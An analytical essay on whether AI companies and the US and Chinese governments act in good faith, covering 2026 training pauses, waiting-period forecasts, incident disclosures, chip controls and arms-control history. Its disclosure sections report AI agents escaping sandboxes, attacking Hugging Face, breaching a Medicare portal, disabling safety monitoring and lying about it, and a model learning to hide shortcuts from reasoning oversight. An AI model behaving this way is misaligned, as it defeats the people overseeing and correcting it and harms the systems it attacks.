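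A cooperative company could defend clauses like these. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, an attacker will use that one, and the careful company's safeguards protect hardly anybody. But a self-interested company would want the same clause, and would also want to decide for itself whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, as OpenAI's clause allows.

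Conditional promises also make each company's behaviour depend on what the others do. If three developers have each promised strong safeguards unless a rival lacks them, one newcomer without such safeguards is enough to release all three from their promises. A forecaster who treats the three promises as independent will therefore be too confident that at least one company will keep its safeguards.

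Anthropic's change of policy should lower an observer's trust, but perhaps not by much. A promise to stop is informative mainly because keeping it might be very expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it became expensive. But it withdrew openly, when it could have kept the wording and reinterpreted it. Nine months later, it delayed a training run even though it was no longer committed to doing so.

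### Three months of pacing

That delay was the last in a series of events that began with an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, thousands of the company's AI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped training for two weeks to improve its security, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

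*'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that by 11 September OpenAI's chief scientist was saying AI development needed to slow down. The same day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman had discussed arranging a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, and he thought every frontier developer should act as if the attack had been its own.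 He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers, and reported in November that they had started work. That commitment was specific enough for outsiders to check, unlike most of the White House pledges.

Altman and Musk welcomed the essay, and within days OpenAI had to slow down. On 20 September an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

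OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said on 28 September that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier Claude model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to other projects, including alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of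 later ones.

Later that day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies had acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down.

### How much time the delays buy

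Forecasters using closely related models have published very different figures for the effect of these measures. Lifland's group puts the effect of the pretraining delay at two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model of how AI research might accelerate. They found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day one by 126 days.

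The difference comes first from which work the companies stop. When Anthropic postpones a pretraining run, the rest of its research continues. Staff can keep looking for better algorithms, with help from the models they already have, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. Delaying one run by six weeks therefore sets overall progress back by only a few days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

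A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. During each wait, researchers have to use the previous model, which makes them slower than they could have been. As long as the next model doesn't arrive before the wait is over, the loss is roughly:

days lost per model = length of the wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

If each new model makes research 25% faster than the last, a 14-day wait loses 14 × (1 − 1/1.25), or 2.8 days, and ten such waits would lose 28 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the loss per model is much shorter than the wait because the model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) uses a simpler calculation that assumes six more generations of models and no progress during the waits, which gives a loss of 6 × 14 = 84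 days.

The estimates also end at different milestones. If the milestone is later, more models have to go through the waiting period before anyone reaches it.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the first two columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

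The first two columns are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. They agree quite well once the milestones are lined up.

All of these figures rest on favorable assumptions about Anthropic's experiment. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period when AI research is accelerating, but Anthropic could end its experiment at any time. If rivals don't wait, the world gains no more time than Anthropic's lead over them, just as an American slowdown that China ignores gains no more time than the American lead.

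### What the delays cost the companies

What the delays show about the companies' motives depends on how much they cost the companies. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total and stopped far more work than Anthropic's delay did. But they are weak evidence of good faith, because each followed an escape. A company that cared only about money would also have stopped, since another attack could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. The second escape came only a month after OpenAI had announced better security, which suggests a lack of competence more than a lack of concern.

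The pause that Altman discussed with his staff would have required less sacrifice from OpenAI than it sounds. Siddiqui reports that demand for the Astra model had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Less training would have freed chips for paying customers. The proposal also depended on rivals agreeing to it, so OpenAI committed to nothing by making it. OpenAI did give something up by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it held the model back the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when another scandal would have been especially unwelcome.

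Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as damage control, since the company says that no actual or suspected incident prompted it. Sceptics have suggested other motives. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. If so, the delay did not set the company back. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. The embedded evaluators should also be able to see how the company is using its chips, and could settle the question by reporting what they see.

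The delay may also have hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than usual, because its competitors had slowed too. A third commenter, who was sympathetic to Anthropic, pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn. The commenter also thought Chinese companies were falling behind because American developers had made it harder to train on American models' outputs.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 issue price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may simply have liked the prospect of rules that bind competitors. But investors who thought six weeks of lost training would seriously damage the business probably wouldn't have bought the shares that morning. A self-interested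 management that foresaw this reaction would have had a good reason to announce the delay.

Anthropic's supporters answer that the delay was only one of several sacrifices. How much the others strengthen their case depends on whether they are separate evidence. Suppose a cooperative company is 1.3 times as likely as a self-interested one to take each of four steps. If the steps are independent, an observer who starts at even odds should end up 74% confident that the company is cooperative. If one plan to reassure investors and legislators could explain all four, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the observer should be only 57% confident. Anthropic announced the steps together, in an essay about the laws it wanted, so the second calculation is probably more accurate. Moving more than 100 staff to safety work stands out from the other steps because the sacrifice continues for as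 long as they stay there.

Häggström, a mathematician, is angrier that Anthropic hasn't adopted the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei won't adopt one that long until his competitors have to. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. He belongs to a camp that calls its position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and lists Mowshowitz and Buterin on the same side.

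The sympathetic commenter defended Amodei by arguing that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and only a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This reasoning, known as the saviour premium in Tan's model, depends entirely on Anthropic's opinion of itself, and OpenAI's leaders could make the same argument with the names swapped. Because sincere and insincere companies alike might act on it, Anthropic's refusal to stop alone is very little evidence of its good faith or bad faith. In the economists' models of competing firms, too, a company can prefer a mutual slowdown and still be unwilling to go first.

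Amodei responds to critics that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit" and that its record shows this. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see, so some of its record isn't evidence of motive.

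### Failures that would have come out anyway

Companies' accounts of their own failures offer another test. A self-interested company that has discovered an embarrassing failure will admit it when

chance of exposure > cost of admitting it / cost of being caught hiding it

If an admission would cost a company $20 million in lost business and a failed cover-up would cost it $100 million, confessing is cheaper on average whenever the company thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. So an admission is good evidence of candour only if the company could probably have kept the secret.

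| Failure | Who else could have discovered it | Would a self-interested company have admitted it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | The victim | Yes |
| OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal | The Australian government | Yes, but perhaps not quickly |
| OpenAI's escape of 20 September | Possibly the chatbot's operator | Perhaps, after the July scandal |
| Anthropic's intrusions during tests | The companies affected | Probably |
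| Google's training error | Almost certainly nobody outside | Only if it expected some credit |

Kahn wrote in September that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents since the Hugging Face attack, including cyberattacks and leaks of users' private images. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. But the victims or their security staff could have traced many of these incidents, and after July journalists and regulators were looking.

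The Medicare case is the least flattering for AI developers. An OpenAI agent broke into a government data portal in June, and Australia's government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether OpenAI's silence was bad faith depends on when it found out. If it knew in June, it acted like a company that hoped nobody would notice. If it discovered the breach while reviewing old records after the July attack, this was mainly a monitoring failure. Either way, the government could not respond for three months.

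OpenAI responded much faster in September, publishing a technical report five days after the escape. This could mean that the company had become more honest, or that hiding an incident had become riskier. The report may also have been incomplete. Kahn writes that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. He adds that OpenAI had not answered his requests for comment.

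Some of OpenAI's later disclosures are more impressive. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this, and it is hard to see what OpenAI gains commercially by admitting that it can't explain why its agent lied.

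OpenAI's risk report of 18 November acknowledged the limits of its defences. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a direct connection to the live internet, and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI still says it cannot guarantee that a more capable model won't escape.

Anthropic reported four intrusions between 30 July and 9 September, in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The timing suggests that Anthropic reported the intrusions partly out of self-interest, because OpenAI's attack had just made the public worry about every developer's tests, and Meta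 and Google confirmed their own intrusions in August and September.

Anthropic's description of the incidents is better evidence of its good faith than its decision to disclose them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. Its own staff had given the models false information about where they were, and a company protecting its reputation would have blamed only that mistake.

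In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google disclosed a training mistake that had no victim and that nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about. It had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty had taught it to keep quiet about them.

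By the test above, this should be the best evidence of candour in the table, but admitting the error also did Google little harm. No customer lost data, the episode supports Google's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning, and researchers gain prestige from such a finding. A self-interested company might well have published it, though probably not if the same error had affected a model customers were already using and the company had no fix.

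None of this shows how many failures the companies have not disclosed. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out what Amodei wrote in the September essay about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Amodei was arguing for embedded evaluators, who would make it more likely that anything a company might prefer to hide is exposed. If they do their job, companies will disclose more, but each disclosure will be weaker evidence of good faith.

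### A developer that is waiting

This record is hard to reconcile with a developer that wants to harm its customers, since such a company would have little reason to stop its own training or publish the ways its models deceive it. The more worrying possibility is a developer that behaves well only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because it would ruin Anthropic's reputation for a very minor gain, but made an exception for the endgame, when superintelligence might be only a few months away. Every episode in this record comes from before that point, so it is weak evidence about what any of these companies would do when they could gain far more by cheating.

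A developer could also be honest and still want something most people don't. Lotz relays reporting by Axios that some Anthropic employees now believe humanity will safely hand authority over to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, and disputes how Axios reported the story. If some staff do hold the view Axios described, they may be sincere, and may make large sacrifices to keep the handover safe. They would count as cooperative by every test in this section, but people who never agreed to a handover would still have reason to stop them.

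## What governments have done so far

Most of what the United States and China have done about AI could come from either of two motives. A self-interested state fears its rival and would settle for a tie that kept it safe, while an adversarial state wants power over its rival and would refuse even a safe tie. Both kinds of state would guard their technology, spy on their rivals and act friendly at summits, so to tell them apart an observer has to look for conduct that only one of them would choose.

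### Chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, after previously aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably take this as a plan for domination, though a United States that merely feared Chinese weapons would also want a large lead. If 90% of fearful states and 95% of dominating ones would restrict chips, an official who had put the chance that the United States was merely fearful at 50% would lower it only to 49% after seeing the controls.

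In December 2025 Trump made an exception and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-tier chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government determined to cripple its rival's AI industry would probably have refused, although one that wanted to keep the rival dependent on American chips might have agreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that in November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own.

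Those missing orders are ambiguous too. If China were racing at full speed, it might buy every chip it could get, so weak demand could mean that it isn't racing. It could also mean that the Chinese government expects the US government to cut off the supply one day, or that Chinese companies can get better chips elsewhere.

One of those other sources was rented computing power. Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. Since 19 November, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the day the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the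 détente. Washington was evidently unwilling to postpone them for a friendlier summit, but either kind of state might have made that choice.

Smuggling is another source. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

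This smuggling is poor evidence of how Beijing would treat an agreement, because middlemen do it for money and China never promised to enforce American export law. Better evidence would be what Chinese officials did about smugglers after signing a deal that banned the trade.

### Copying

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models, but distillation isn't illegal in itself.

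Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. The researchers published their method, so they are unlikely to have seen it as secret theft. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

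American officials had raised the matter privately in July, at talks with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. According to an American official, it said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to distil American models. This looks like the behaviour of a self-interested state that benefits from its companies' conduct and sees no reason to stop it without getting something in return.

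Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. This isn't equivalent to what OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of doing, because the makers of open models invite people to build on them, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the alleged conduct. But American use of Chinese models makes it harder to describe one country's whole AI industry as parasitic on the other's.

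Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap, and the answer directly affects forecasts. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has a motive for its answer, since the American account supports tighter restrictions and the other flatters Chinese engineers.

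If the American official is right, China would slow down a good deal when America did, because there would be less to copy. Take the nine-month lead used earlier, suppose that American progress falls to half speed, and assume that the part of Chinese progress that depends on American models also falls by half:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American models | Chinese speed after the American slowdown | Extra time before China catches up |
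|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 10 months |
| 50% | 75% | 18 months |
| 80% | 60% | 45 months |

Officials who blame distillation for China's success should be the most willing to try a domestic slowdown, but the government they serve says it can't risk one.

### Talks

On the day of the advisory, Bessent rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In stag hunt terms, he put the chance of Chinese restraint at roughly zero, and at zero racing is the right choice whenever it beats holding back alone. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The paper could be right about the payoffs even if Bessent was right that China wouldn't pause. But a Chinese official who heard Bessent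 would also have lowered their estimate of the chance of American restraint, which makes Bessent's prediction more likely to come true.

Amodei called for pacing four days later, and other technology leaders joined him. By then, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington later that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but neither committed to slowing down.

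The U.S. and China did not quite agree on what they were discussing. The White House said the leaders had settled on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement, issued a day after the American one, announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

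A government risks almost nothing by setting up a warning channel, so doing so is weak evidence of good faith. Using the channel would be stronger evidence. Bessent wants each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, which means telling a rival about an embarrassing failure and perhaps about a secret capability. News of OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal took three months to reach the Australian government, even though Australia is an American ally. Neither the U.S. nor China has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

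Even when a channel between governments works, they may not trust the messages sent over it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experps propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the scenario that most worries a group of American and Chinese security experts, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the victim has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. The other government would say that the AI acted alone whether or not it had attacked, so the victim could not rely on that message alone. The channel is therefore most useful if the two sides have already exchanged enough warnings that reflect badly on themselves, before any crisis, for each to have checked some of the other's claims.

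Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Such warmth may be sincere, but it is easy to display, and an arrangement that depends on two men's rapport would not reassure a forecaster looking to 2035.

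Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position doesn't show that China is more cooperative, because China is behind and a self-interested country in that position has good reason to want limits on the leader, as the fictional China in *AI 2027* does when it asks for a treaty.

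### Humans in the loop

Bessent reported one agreement from Shenzhen, which is that both leaders accept that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Generals in both countries presumably want to keep such decisions for themselves anyway, so the promise barely constrains them. Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, because a command approved by a person looks the same from outside as one issued by a machine.

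A day after Bessent spoke, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

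The two November decisions suggest that Washington will endorse human control in principle but avoid being bound to it. The autonomous weapons rules would cover many more systems than the Shenzhen promise does, and the Pentagon is investing in those systems. An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a target of having an Autonomous Warfare Command running by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

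A state would resist a binding treaty on autonomous weapons if it planned to use them aggressively, or if it expected to obey the treaty while its enemies cheated. Russia and the United States both resist such a treaty, but they may have different motives. Neither would show good faith just by accepting a nonbinding text. A government that wanted to prove its good faith could propose ways for others to check its weapons.

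### What would separate fear from ambition

The clearest test of whether a state is driven by fear or seeks dominance is whether it would accept inspections that expose its own programme. A state seeking dominance would have much more to lose from inspections because it has a plan to hide. Suppose 30% of fearful states would admit inspectors, but only 5% of dominance-seeking states would. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely should be 86% confident that a state is fearful after seeing it admit inspectors.

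A refusal is much weaker evidence, lowering that confidence from 50% to 42% on the same figures. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why so many harmless states would refuse. An inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to plan an attack. Two states can both prefer a deal to an arms race and still fail to agree, because any access that reveals enough to satisfy one state would put the other at risk.

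A conditional offer could also help reveal each side's motives. The United States might propose to relax its chip controls if China accepted verified limits on training. If the United States were acting out of fear, it would welcome China's acceptance, but if it wanted dominance, it would lose its advantage and so would make the offer only if it were sure China would refuse. The offer would therefore be informative only if Beijing could realistically accept the terms. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping export controls out of the safety dialogue, so that technical experts can build confidence without bargaining. This probably makes the talks more durable, but it also removes one of the few bargains that would reveal what either side wants.

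Joint research is a smaller step, but it carries its own risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two examples. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train a model to do so. Research on how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese developers.

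*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares research areas by how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of monitoring a treaty. A state that helps build tools for inspecting itself gives somewhat better evidence of its intentions than one that only attends a dialogue, though it can still refuse to let anyone use them.

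### Fifty years of arms control

States have been making promises about weapons for much longer than about AI, and historians now know which ones they broke.

| Agreement | Inspections | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Nuclear safeguards in Iraq, 1980s | Only at sites Iraq declared | Iraq pursued a bomb, undetected until after the 1991 war |
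| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | On site until 2001 | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned one |
| New START, 2010 | Up to 18 a year until 2020 | Both sides cut their forces to the limits by 2018. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the biological weapons ban and then expanded its own programme (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

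Some of the people in the Soviet programme were afraid, although it looks like a plain case of an adversarial state. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Alibek changed his mind in 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet inspection team and found nothing. Inspections two decades earlier might have exposed the Soviet programme and removed one of its scientists' reasons for working on it.

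Inspections can give false reassurance when inspectors see only what a state declares, as happened in Iraq. Iraq carried out part of its secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, the same complex that international inspectors were visiting. The AI equivalent would be a state that opened its best-known data centres to inspectors and trained its most dangerous model in a building nearby.

Governments accept inspectors most readily for weapons they have already decided they can do without, so inspected treaties might have a better record of compliance even if the inspectors achieved nothing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this kind of self-selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found that joining the treaty still made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons. That treaty combines inspections with other incentives,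 so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the inspectors.

Inspections also do not preserve an agreement when political relations worsen. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's nuclear build-up. A conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without consensus this year. Perry World House sees more promise in narrow agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than in rebuilding the old treaties.

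### Counting missiles and counting chips

Like nuclear material, advanced chips come from few factories and are hard to hide in bulk. But inspectors would find it harder to detect a violation involving chips than one involving missiles, because a chip can train a forbidden model one week and run a hospital's billing software the next, whereas a missile that violates a treaty remains in violation.

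If inspectors visit on n randomly chosen days a year, and a violation lasts d days, the chance that at least one visit coincides with it is

1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ

Inspectors who visited the right site 18 times a year would be certain to arrive during a violation that lasted all year, 79% likely to arrive during one that lasted a month, and 29% likely to arrive during a week-long training run. Occasional visits of the kind New START relied on would therefore miss most short violations. An agreement on AI needs continuous monitoring devices, or records of past computing work that a violator can't alter.

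Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more general reason for pessimism in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They rate technologies on how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's armed forces and economy. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need a lot of access, and that access exposes a lot of secrets if the technology is deeply embedded. Technologies with both problems, which seem to include AI chips, fall into what they call a dead zone, where arms control rarely succeeds.

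Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that substantial preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training to levels that nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need ways to verify what a chip had done without revealing the model or its data, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly. If Baker is right, engineers can move AI chips out of the dead zone by making forbidden uses easier to recognise with limited access. Governments partly control how much is invested in this work before a crisis, and a government's spending on it is another small sign of whether it wants a deal.

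The nuclear comparison may also understate the danger of cheating on an AI agreement. Each superpower kept thousands of warheads under its treaties, so a rival gained little by hiding a few missiles. If a short period of secret AI research could produce a decisive lead, a much smaller breach would matter. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that states combine mutual restraint and assurance with resilience, which would make them less dependent on catching every breach.

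### Planning for two Chinas

A government that can't tell what its rival wants can still look for policies that work in either case. Sullivan, who now teaches at Harvard, attempted this with Tal Feldman in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The essay describes eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is truly racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. It sets out an American strategy for each world.

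| What AI turns out to be | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Consider a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, or a fragile agreement on mutual restraint | Protect the lead, and slow down alone if safety requires it |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Race defensively and prepare the country for attacks | Holding back is more attractive, but China might race in secret |
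| More limited, hard to copy | Settle in for a long contest of innovation | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety |
| More limited, easy to copy | Compete to spread American systems abroad | Compete as with earlier technologies such as 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the other worlds. They want intelligence agencies to watch for signs such as shifts in Chinese investment and update the odds of each world.

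Whether to launch a crash programme in case China is racing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme does 10 units of harm if China isn't racing, because it starts an unnecessary race, and that failing to launch it does 30 if China is. Launching is then better if the chance that China is racing exceeds 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If an unnecessary race does 60 units of harm instead of 10, the threshold rises to 67%. Two advisers who both put the chance at 50% would give opposite advice if one thought losing to China was worse and the other thought an unnecessary race was worse.

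Whether a country is racing doesn't show whether it is acting in good faith. In the essay, a China that isn't racing still copies American breakthroughs and sells cheap versions of them around the world. A China that is racing might be doing so purely from fear. The third question therefore measures investment, which satellites and company accounts can partly reveal, rather than motive. That may be enough for choosing a research budget, but not for deciding whether to sign a treaty, because the worst partner would be a state that was holding back only until the treaty gave it a better chance to win.

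Sullivan and Feldman also expect that a China that isn't racing would probably start "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. Beijing can still expect to catch up later, so evidence that it is restrained today is a much weaker guide to how it would act after losing that hope.
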